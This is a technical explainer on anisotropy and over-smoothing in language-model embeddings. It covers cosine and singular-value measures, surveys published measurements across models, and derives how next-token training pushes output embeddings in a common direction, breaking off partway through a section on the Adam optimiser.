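# Anisotropy and over-smoothing in language model embeddings, and how token similarity and singular values measure them

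## What are embeddings, and how can their spread be described?

A language model computes with numbers, so it first turns text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. The number of entries in an embedding is its dimension, $d$. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and embeddings of dimension 512.

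A token's embedding is a vector in $d$-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. Much of what a model can do with a token depends on where its embedding lies relative to the others, and embeddings often lie closer together than one would expect. Embeddings are anisotropic when they concentrate in a few directions regardless of the text. In over-smoothing, the token embeddings within a single text become hard to tell apart.

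### Three kinds of embedding

The word "embedding" can refer to different objects in the same model. Input embeddings form a table with one row per vocabulary item. The model looks up the row for each token, so "bank" starts from the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. Contextual embeddings are the vectors the model computes for a text's tokens at each layer, and these differ between the two occurrences of "bank". Stacking the contextual embeddings of a text's $m$ tokens at one layer as rows gives the $m \times d$ token matrix, where $d$ is the length of each vector.

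Output embeddings form another fixed table, at the far end of the model. To predict the next token, the model takes the final contextual embedding $h$ of the latest token and computes its dot product with the output embedding $w_v$ of every vocabulary item $v$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot w_v)}{\sum_u \exp(h \cdot w_u)}$$

Engineers also call this table the unembedding matrix. The names "input embedding" and "output embedding" come from Press and Wolf's *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), which recommended using one table for both jobs, called weight tying. Small models often still tie their weights, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Larger models mostly keep separate tables. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters use one table, and those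 with 8 billion or more use two.

Separate input and output tables end up quite different. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) fitted the best linear map from the input table to the output table of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with separate tables. Even after this mapping, the two vectors for the same token had an average cosine similarity (defined below; 1 is perfect agreement) of only 0.574. When they compared both tables with the single table of a tied OLMo, the similarity was 0.719 for the output table and 0.525 for the input table. The two OLMo models had somewhat different training data, but pairs from other model families gave the same ordering. Results about the "input embeddings" of a tied model are therefore largely about output embeddings.

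A stack of blocks sits between the two tables, with six blocks in the encoder of the 2017 transformer and twelve in the base version of BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder. Each block begins with attention, the only step in which the tokens of a text influence one another. The model computes a weight for every pair of tokens from their current vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and makes each token's weights sum to one. Each token then receives a weighted average of linearly transformed versions of the text's vectors. Models that generate text from left to right give later tokens zero weight. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different transformations. A residual connection adds the result to the token's old vector. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the new vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Finally,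 a feed-forward part, made of two linear maps with a simple non-linear function between them, processes each token separately, with its own residual connection and normalisation. Many later models normalise before each part instead of after it.

### Direction, mean and isotropy

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

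Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular. An average cosine well above zero between unrelated tokens therefore suggests that their embeddings cluster around similar directions.

Ethayarajh (2019) built on this in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which treats embeddings as isotropic if they are "directionally uniform". For such embeddings, the cosine similarity between randomly paired tokens from different texts averages 0. An average closer to 1 means that the embeddings lie in a narrower cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, the average is close to 1.

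Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to measure. Under their stricter definition, a cloud of points is isotropic when its variance is equal in every direction, meaning that its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix. A ball is therefore isotropic wherever it is centered. Their score, also called IsoScore, is $(k-1)/(n-1)$ for a cloud that spreads evenly over $k$ of $n$ dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a line is the least isotropic shape and scores 0, a flat disk scores 0.5, and a ball scores 1.

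The definitions can give different results even for four points in the plane. Seen from the origin, the points (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) lie in a narrow cone, and every pair has a cosine of at least 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), from each point is called centring, and it gives (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every pair is now perpendicular or opposite, with a cosine of 0 or −1, although the cloud has kept its shape and is still spread evenly in both directions. Conversely, the average cosine can be 0 even when all the points lie along a single dimension. If they lie on a line through the origin, half on each side, then half of all random pairs have cosine 1 and half have cosine −1.

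The mean of real embeddings is far from zero. Rudman and colleagues ran GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and found that the entries of the mean vector ranged from −32.36 to 198.19. Rudman and Eickhoff, in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), state that zero-mean data have an average cosine of 0 whatever their shape. This is slightly too strong, because the average cosine of independently drawn pairs equals the squared length of the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1, and that mean can differ from zero even when the original mean is zero. For example, one point at 3 and three points at −1 on a line have mean zero but an average cosine of 0.25. Centring usually brings the average cosine close to zero, but doesn't guarantee it.

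The average cosine remains the usual measure of anisotropy, mostly because it is easy to compute. Some recent work reports it alongside a variance measure and treats the two as capturing separate properties. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), for instance, computes the average cosine from 1,000 token pairs in each layer and IsoScore from 5,000 token embeddings.

### Singular values

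Singular values describe a cloud of embeddings in more detail by measuring how far it extends in each of several perpendicular directions. Each row of the token matrix $X$ is a point, and the first direction is the line through the origin that gives the largest sum of squared projections of the points. The square root of that sum is the first singular value, $\sigma_1$. The second, $\sigma_2$, is defined the same way among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The full list, in descending order, is the spectrum. The singular value decomposition factors the matrix as $X = U \Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions, the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and $U$ holds each token's position along each direction, divided by that direction's singular value. A sentence of 20 tokens in a 768-dimensional model has at most 20 nonzero singular values, because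 20 points span at most 20 dimensions.

A text of two tokens in two dimensions can be worked by hand. Let the tokens be (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both arrows point close to the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the longest axis. Each token's projection onto it is $3/\sqrt{2}$. The squared projections are 4.5 each and sum to 9, so $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{9} = 3$. Along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the projections are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Their squares sum to 1, so $\sigma_2 = 1$. The cosine between the tokens is $4/5 = 0.8$.

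If both tokens move to their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), they become identical and span only one direction, and the singular values become 3 and 0. Replacing (1, 2) with (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to (2, 1), makes both singular values $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, so the spectrum is perfectly even. The condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest, 3 in the original example) and the singular-value entropy each summarize this evenness in one number.

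Centring also changes the singular values. Subtracting the midpoint from the original tokens leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with singular values 1 and 0. The long axis has disappeared because it reflected only the direction the two tokens had in common. In an uncentred matrix, the largest singular value can mostly reflect the cloud's position rather than its shape.

### Alike across texts, or alike within one

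Anisotropy concerns vectors from different texts, while over-smoothing concerns tokens from the same text, a distinction Chen, Shou and colleagues (2023) make explicitly in *Alleviating Over-smoothing for Unsupervised Sentence Representation*. They write that anisotropy gives all pairs of sentences in a dataset nearly the same similarity score, while over-smoothing raises the similarity among the tokens of a single sentence. They also use "over-smoothing" for a sentence's vectors becoming similar at neighbouring layers, which is different from tokens becoming similar within a layer.

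Either condition can occur without the other. Imagine the arrows starting at the centre of a globe and ending on its surface.

In one drawing, every token of every text lands in Iceland. Any two arrows have a cosine above 0.99, so the anisotropy is extreme. But the tokens of each text are scattered over the whole island, and two tokens of the same text are no closer together than two tokens of different texts.

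In the other drawing, all tokens of one text land in Lima, those of a second in Oslo, those of a third in Perth, and so on, with the texts spread evenly around the globe. Arrows from different texts have an average cosine near 0, but all arrows from the same text coincide, so over-smoothing is complete.

Token similarity is the mean cosine over all pairs of different tokens in one text. In the Iceland drawing, it is also above 0.99, because everything is in Iceland. Chen and colleagues call anisotropy and over-smoothing "completely diverse", and they are distinct concepts, but token similarity alone cannot distinguish them. It has to be compared with the average cosine across texts.

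Ethayarajh made that comparison on real models by measuring how alike the words of a sentence were in each layer and subtracting the cross-text average. GPT-2 resembled the Iceland drawing because, in most layers, words from the same sentence were no more alike than words picked at random. In ELMo, a 2018 model built on a recurrent network instead of a transformer, the words of a sentence became more alike in the upper layers, which brought it closer to the Lima drawing, although ELMo was also anisotropic. BERT fell between the two, as its words became less alike in the upper layers but stayed more alike than random pairs. For both BERT and ELMo, similarity within a sentence exceeded the cross-text average by more than 0.20 in all but one layer. That figure probably overstates the effect, because Ethayarajh compared each word with the sentence's mean vector, which includes the word itself,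 but subtracted a baseline computed from pairs. For example, ten mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0, but each has a cosine of 0.32 with their mean.

Measurement can also blur the distinction between anisotropy and over-smoothing. In *CSE-SFP*, Zhang, Song and Li (2025) restate the distinction for large generative models, then measure over-smoothing by token similarity and anisotropy by the singular values of the same sentence's token matrix. Both measures therefore use only the tokens of a single sentence, and neither compares that sentence with any other.

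### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of over-smoothing comes from graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items (nodes), such as papers that cite each other. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) showed that a standard layer in these networks replaces each node's vector with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' vectors. A little averaging helps because it makes nodes in the same cluster more alike, but too much mixes the clusters. On a citation network, adding this averaging to a two-layer classifier raised accuracy from 56% to 80%. When an untrained network was applied to a karate club of 34 members in two factions, two layers separated the factions fairly well, but three or more blended them. The paper also proved that repeating the averaging endlessly drives all nodes in a connected part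 of the graph to values that no longer depend on their individual features. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to BERT by treating tokens as nodes and attention weights as the strengths of the links.

Research on anisotropy began with static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that these vectors share a large common component: the length of their mean is between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. Even after centring, about ten of 300 directions dominated, and the top two largely encoded word frequency. They subtracted the mean and then removed the strongest few directions, three for word2vec and two for GloVe. The usual practice is to discard the weakest directions as noise, but removing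 the strongest improved scores on sentence-similarity tests by an average of 4% over 21 datasets. An approximation of their isotropy measure reaches its ideal value only if the mean is zero and all singular values are equal, so it combines two properties that later definitions separate. Ethayarajh (2019) then studied anisotropy in contextual embeddings.

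## How narrow is the cone in real language models?

Researchers usually measure how narrow the cone is by the average cosine similarity, mostly computed layer by layer. Published values run from about 0.01 to 0.9999, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers measured.

### What the average cosine detects

Scale each of $n$ embeddings to length 1, call the results $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and let $\bar u$ be their mean. The cosine of a pair is now just its dot product, and the squared length of the mean expands into a sum over all pairs:

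$$\|\bar u\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot u_j = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\overline{\cos}$$

Here $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine over pairs of different embeddings, and the term $1/n$ comes from the dot product of each vector with itself. With thousands of embeddings that term is negligible, so the average cosine is almost exactly $\|\bar u\|^2$. It is near 0 when the directions cancel out and near 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

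The length $\|\bar u\|$ is also the average cosine between an embedding and the direction of the mean, so it measures the width of the cone. If all embeddings are at the same angle from the cone's axis, an average cosine of 0.6 between pairs of embeddings puts them 39° from the axis, 0.85 puts them 23° from it, and 0.99 less than 6°. Even 39° is narrow, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

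The same number can be read as a displacement. Write each embedding as $\mu + r$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all embeddings and $r$ is what remains for that token. If the remainders all have length $\rho$ and are roughly perpendicular to $\mu$ and to one another, any two embeddings have cosine

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \rho^2}$$

At an average cosine of 0.6, the shared part is about 1.2 times as long as the individual part, and at 0.99 it is about ten times as long. A "narrow cone" can therefore be a round cloud far from the origin, like the four points around (10, 0) in the earlier example. Centring removes the shared part, $\mu$, so the average cosine falls to about zero whether the cloud is flat or round. A different statistic is therefore needed to describe the centred cloud.

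Some papers also report the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses both this ratio and the average cosine. When all embeddings have the same length, the average cosine is the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.81. When lengths differ, longer embeddings affect the ratio more.

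### The 2019 measurements and their baseline

Ethayarajh ran sentences from five years of a sentence-similarity benchmark through ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, keeping only words that occurred in at least five different contexts. The study calculated each layer's average cosine from 1,000 randomly sampled contextual embeddings, without centring them. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also had narrower cones in higher layers, though BERT's average was much higher in its second-last layer than in its last. The average was about zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and ignores the rest of the sentence.

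Ethayarajh inferred that a narrow cone is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three models. The paper also mentions that the static vectors of word2vec's skip-gram version aren't isotropic either, so anisotropy can occur without context.

Ethayarajh's more durable contribution was to correct each similarity score by subtracting the average cosine between random words in the same layer. For example, if the embeddings of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0, context hardly changes "dog". But if random words average 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" are less alike than two random words, so context changes it a great deal. On the corrected scores, a word's occurrences became less alike in the higher layers of all three models. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among those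 that changed most with context, which is surprising because they have so few meanings.

Subtracting the baseline limits the score to at most 1 minus the baseline. In GPT-2's last layer, the baseline is so high that even a word with the same embedding in every context would score close to 0. This ceiling would keep scores low however context-specific the layer was, but Ethayarajh took the low scores to mean that the layer is almost maximally context-specific.

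Recent work still corrects for anisotropy by subtracting a baseline. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which studies text that mixes two languages, found that unrelated questions had average cosine similarities above 0.90 in several Qwen models. It subtracts a separate baseline for each model and layer. It also describes a normalisation that divides the result by 1 minus the baseline, so that the maximum score is 1 again.

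### Newer transformers

The widest recent survey covers 21 decoders, the transformers that generate text from left to right, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) gave each model the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. In each layer, they averaged the cosines of 5,000 random pairs of uncentred contextual embeddings. The average exceeded 0.85 around the middle of every model, although XGLM-4.5B also had a dip to 0.57 in its middle layers. At the layer where each model mixed languages most, the average was 0.86 for BLOOM-560M, 0.95 for BLOOM-7.1B and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B.

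In four of the five model families, average token similarity rose quickly after the input, stayed high for most of the network and dropped sharply in the last two layers. GPT-2's cone was narrowest in the final layers, where the cones of these models widen, so the 2019 finding that cones narrow towards the top doesn't hold for decoders in general.

Some decoders have much wider cones, at least for some tokens. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared only the last tokens of different prompts. Their average cosine was around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers. An average of 0.2 puts the embeddings about 63° from the cone's axis. The survey of 21 decoders included neither Llama nor Mistral, so the difference from its results could come from the model family or from the choice of token.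 The Pythia figure leaves out the final layer, and *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) traces the isotropy it found in the large Pythia models to the final layer normalisation.

BERT's cone was wider than GPT-2's in 2019, and one suspect was the direction of attention. BERT is an encoder, in which each token attends to the words on both sides, while a decoder's tokens attend only to what came before. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, expected that giving Llama models attention in both directions would widen the cone. They took the contextual embeddings of words from a word-sense benchmark, drew 1,000 random samples and computed the average cosine layer by layer, without centring. In Sheared-Llama-1.3B, two-way attention raised the average in every layer. (The paper's conclusion has it increasing "isotropy", which is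 the opposite of its own results and presumably a slip.)

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of two-way attention, because the two-way model had also gone through extra training to predict masked words. Further training with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together sentences that people have labelled as similar and pushes others apart, produced the narrowest cone of all the variants, while an unsupervised version, which needs no labels, produced the widest. The training objective matters at least as much here as two-way attention.

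### Tables, tokens and whole sentences

All of these figures describe contextual embeddings. The fixed input tables look very different, as the figures below from *Kronecker Embeddings* show. Both columns are for uncentred input tables.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
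| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The paper describes GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as about 60 times more anisotropic than any other model except the tiny SmolLM2, based on the length of the mean vector. This comparison is mistaken because that length depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding in a table by ten makes the mean ten times longer but leaves every cosine unchanged. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is unremarkable and SmolLM2 is the outlier. If all the embeddings in a table had the same length, that length would be about 100 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. If the lengths vary, a minority of very long embeddings may be pulling the GPT-OSS mean away from the origin, but neither case involves a narrow cone.

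A model's input embedding table can be far less anisotropic than its internal vectors. In Gemma-3-1B, the table averages 0.06, while *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports an anisotropy of 0.997 for the internal vectors, and 0.982 after instruction tuning.

The most extreme published figure comes from Mamba, a state-space model without attention. Mamba reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is the current input and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on that input. Another matrix turns the state into an output for each token. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) used the raw state of the 130-million-parameter Mamba at the end of each sentence as the sentence's vector. The average cosine over 1,000 pairs of uncentred sentence vectors was 0.9999, which puts the vectors about half a degree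 from the cone's axis. The first few coordinates for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

The small differences between such similar states can still carry information. A classifier trained on the raw states reached 79% accuracy on a two-class sentiment benchmark, which would be impossible if those differences carried none. On another benchmark, however, a classifier trained on the same kind of vector to recognise grammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Wagh and Singh attribute this failure to the nearly constant input.

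They also argue that the cone is a property of Mamba's raw state, not of the whole model, because averaging the model's token outputs gave a mean cosine of only 0.453 for ten unrelated sentences. But in their larger test, on 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark, the averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966, which is evidence against this claim. Some of those pairs are close in meaning, which raises the mean, but that can hardly explain a rise from 0.45 to nearly 1. RoBERTa, a transformer encoder of about the same size, reached 0.9839 on the same pairs with the same averaging.

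Averaging tokens narrows a cone by itself. In the sum $\mu + r$, every token contributes the same $\mu$, while the remainders partly cancel. If tokens have an average cosine of $c$ and their remainders are unrelated, the averages of $m$ tokens have a cosine of

$$\frac{mc}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

For $c = 0.6$ and sentences of 20 tokens, this gives 0.97. The effect is weaker in real sentences because their remainders have something in common. Even so, a sentence-level figure of 0.97 may come from tokens in a much wider cone.

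### What remains after centring

Models with the same average cosine can differ greatly in how their embeddings spread around the mean. Holmström and colleagues measured this spread by counting how many perpendicular directions they needed to account for 98% of the variance, after subtracting the mean. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 dimensions and an average cosine of 0.99. OPT's embeddings fill most of that space and required 3,477 directions, while Qwen3's are close to flat and required only two, the smallest number the procedure allows.

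Those two dominant directions in Qwen3 carried little information about a text's language. A simple classifier using only those two identified the language with about chance accuracy, while one using all the other directions was right at least 96% of the time.

Razzhigaev's group measured the centred shape with a different score. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, ran encoders and decoders on English Wikipedia, collected contextual embeddings in batches of at least 4,096, centred them and computed

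$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

from the singular values. This is the share of the variance that lies along the strongest direction. A perfectly even cloud in 4,096 dimensions would score 1/4,096, and a score of 1 means that all the points lie on a line.

In decoders, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Falcon and OPT, the score was low at both ends of the network and highest in the middle. AIRI, one of the institutes behind the work, says it was close to 1 in the central layers of all the decoders. In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, the score varied much less between layers. Across training checkpoints of two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the score rose and then levelled off.

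This bell-shaped curve and the plateau in average cosine that the survey of 21 decoders found both peak in the middle layers and are both called anisotropy, but they describe different properties. For OPT, the two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. At the layer that Holmström and colleagues examined, it took 2,144 directions to account for 90% of OPT-6.7B's variance, so no single direction can have held nearly all of it.

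A few extremely long vectors could explain the gap, because the score adds up squares, though neither paper tests this. If one vector of length 100 is added to 4,095 centred vectors of length 1, it contributes about 70% of the sum of squares, while the average cosine barely changes. Two studies that sample tokens differently could therefore get very different scores from the same layer.

### One cone or several clusters?

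Subtracting a single mean treats the embeddings as one cloud. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argued that embeddings form isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and that they are isotropic once this structure is taken into account. Vectors can be spread evenly within each cluster even when the full set is very uneven.

The average cosine can suggest a single cone even when the points form two separate clusters. In a simple example in the plane, four points lie one unit to the left of, to the right of, above and below (10, 10), and another four lie the same way around (10, −10). Every cosine is above 0.99 within a cluster and close to 0 between clusters, so the average for independently drawn pairs is about 0.5. No point lies near the horizontal axis, but that average would suggest a single cone around it, 45° from axis to edge.

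Centring the whole set moves the clusters to (0, 10) and (0, −10). The vertical direction then holds 99.5% of the variance, even though the average cosine is exactly 0, as it would be for an isotropic set. Centring each cluster on its own mean instead leaves the points spread equally in both directions. So the same eight points look like a cone, a line or an even cloud, depending on which mean, if any, is subtracted.

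Whether real models resemble this example depends partly on the measure. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) grouped contextual embeddings with a standard clustering algorithm, centred each group and measured its isotropy. BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic by this measure. GPT-2 was still far from isotropic, which contradicts the earlier result. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the results may differ because the earlier work used cosine similarity. The algebra of the average cosine supports this explanation. Inside a centred cluster of almost any shape, the average will be near zero, so a low value there is weak evidence that the embeddings are evenly spread.

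BERT and RoBERTa embeddings are better described as several fairly round clusters than as a single narrow cone. Their average cosine similarity is high because the clusters lie on the same side of the origin. Centring each cluster separately also makes GPT-2's embeddings more isotropic, but considerable anisotropy remains within the clusters.

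## How does training push token vectors in a common direction?

Centring widens the cone because it removes a large component that the embeddings share. That component comes partly from training models to predict the next token. Nearly every training step moves the output embeddings of rare tokens in the same direction, and the usual optimiser makes the whole embedding table drift as a result.

### The gradient for one output embedding

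At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability $P(t)$ to the correct next token $t$. The cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\log P(t)$, which is 0 if the model is certain and right. With the softmax formula, it becomes

$$L = -h \cdot w_t + \log \sum_u \exp(h \cdot w_u)$$

where $h$ is the final contextual embedding, usually called the hidden state. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to the output embedding $w_v$ is $P(v)\,h$, and $-h \cdot w_t$ contributes $-h$ for the correct token only. The gradient is therefore

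$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (P(v) - y_v)\,h$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent takes a step against the gradient. Over many positions $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, the total step is

$$\Delta w_v = \eta \Big( \sum_{i:\, v \text{ correct}} h_i \;-\; \sum_i P_i(v)\, h_i \Big)$$

The left-hand sum pulls $w_v$ towards the hidden states where $v$ was the next token. The right-hand sum pushes it away from every hidden state, in proportion to the probability the model gave $v$ there.

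If a token is never correct, training only pushes its vector away from hidden states. When the model gives the token roughly the same small probability everywhere, its vector moves opposite to the average hidden state, $\bar h$, as do the vectors of all other such tokens. Hidden states often lie in a cone themselves, so $\bar h$ is long and the push is steady. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes would mostly cancel.

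The push also helps the model predict. With $h_i = \bar h + r_i$, a token's score is $\bar h \cdot w_v + r_i \cdot w_v$, and the $\bar h \cdot w_v$ part is the same in every context. A token that occurs once in a million positions should have a low score in almost every context, and moving its embedding against $\bar h$ lowers all its scores. Once the model's average probability for the token matches its real frequency, the pull and push along $\bar h$ roughly balance.

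### Representation degeneration

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) used this push in a common direction to explain why the token embeddings of a translation model lay in a cone. The model was the 2017 English–German transformer, which uses one embedding table for both input and output. Almost all pairs of its embeddings had positive cosine similarity, and a recurrent translation model gave similar results. In contrast, word2vec vectors and the output weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier were spread around the origin.

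Their analysis begins with a vocabulary item that never occurs in the training text. With everything else in the model fixed, its embedding $w$ affects the loss only through

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\big(\exp(h_i \cdot w) + C_i\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of hidden states and $C_i$ collects the contributions of all other tokens. Suppose some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state, which Gao and colleagues call a uniformly negative direction. Moving $w$ along $v$ then lowers every term, and the loss keeps falling however far $w$ goes. The best position for $w$ is infinitely far away.

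A uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For the hidden states (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), the hull is a vertical line segment that misses the origin, and (−1, 0) is a uniformly negative direction. If we add a hidden state at (−1, 0), the hull contains the origin, because the origin lies midway between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and no direction is negative for both of these states.

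Layer normalisation makes the condition likely. Its output is $h = g \odot z + b$, where $z$ is the standardised vector, $g$ and $b$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of $z$ always sum to zero, so every output satisfies

$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{g_k} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{g_k}$$

All hidden states therefore lie on one flat surface, and so does their hull. The surface contains the origin only if the right-hand side is exactly zero, and nothing in training pushes it to that value. The proof doesn't establish how strong the effect is, because the surface may pass very close to the origin. It also doesn't cover Llama and other models whose final normalisation neither subtracts the mean nor adds a shift.

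Gao and colleagues extend the result from absent words to rare ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of sentences that contain the word. If the loss on the other sentences is strongly convex, with curvature at least $\alpha$, and the loss on the word's own sentences stays below $B$ in size and has curvature no lower than $-\beta$, the squared distance between the word's best position and that of an absent word is at most

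$$\frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha + \beta)}$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the distance shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency. Two rare words are absent from almost the same set of sentences, so their best positions are close to each other. As with absent words, this analysis assumes the rest of the model is fixed and already well trained, but in real training the hidden states move too.

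BERT's vocabulary includes 994 placeholder entries that never occurred in training, as inputs or targets, so the only gradients they received from the loss came from this push. If the push also dominates for rare words, their vectors should be more similar to the placeholders than those of common words are. The average cosine similarity with the placeholders is 0.63 for a thousand of the rarest entries and 0.27 for a thousand of the most frequent.

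To counter this, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between all pairs of embeddings to the loss. This is nearly the same as penalising the squared length of the mean of the unit-length embeddings, by the identity derived earlier for the average cosine. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the penalty lowered a recurrent language model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 65.8 to 64.1. It also raised English–German translation quality from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (2020) that degeneration is still likely under certain conditions even with this penalty.

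### Why the pushes should cancel

The push on the wrong tokens has an exact counterweight. At any position, the probabilities sum to one and exactly one token is correct, so the steps of all output embeddings add up to

$$\eta \sum_v (y_v - P(v))\,h = \eta\,(1 - 1)\,h = 0$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, the hidden state might be (1, 0) and the predicted probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first token correct. At a learning rate of 1, the embeddings move by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 along the first coordinate. The two wrong tokens move in the same direction, but the correct token moves the opposite way by their combined distance, so the mean embedding doesn't change.

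Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) used this cancellation in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* to show that the existing explanation of anisotropy was incomplete. Earlier work had traced most of the anisotropy to a shift of the whole table away from the origin and found the embeddings almost isotropic around their mean. In the small version of GPT-2, centring the table raises a common isotropy score from 0.12 to 0.91, where 1 is ideal. That work attributed the shift to a "common enemy effect", in which all the wrong tokens at each position move away from the same hidden state. This account is right about the directions of the steps but leaves out their sizes. Under plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, the sizes always balance, so the mean can't move.

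A mean of zero doesn't rule out a high average cosine. If one frequent token sits at 99 on a line and 99 rare tokens sit at −1, the average cosine is 0.96, because almost all pairs are two rare tokens pointing the same way. The mechanism Gao and colleagues describe could therefore produce a cone of rare tokens without shifting the table's mean. But under plain gradient descent, it can't explain the shift of the mean that researchers observe in trained models.

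Shifting every output embedding by the same vector leaves the probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged, so the loss does not favour such a shift. Subtracting a vector $\mu$ from every embedding lowers all scores at a position by $h \cdot \mu$, where $h$ is the hidden state, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) subtracts the mean embedding after every training step. This keeps the scores closer to zero and reduces the rounding errors that can destabilise training.

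This weakens the claim by Gao and colleagues that the cone limits what the model can express. When the output table is separate from the input table, removing the common shift doesn't change any prediction, so the shift can't limit the predictions. The gains from their penalty must have come from some other effect, perhaps on the table's use as the input table as well.

### How Adam moves the mean

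Language models rarely learn by plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter: one of its gradient, $\hat m$, and one of its squared gradient, $\hat v$. It then changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with small gradients thus take larger steps than they would under plain gradient descent.

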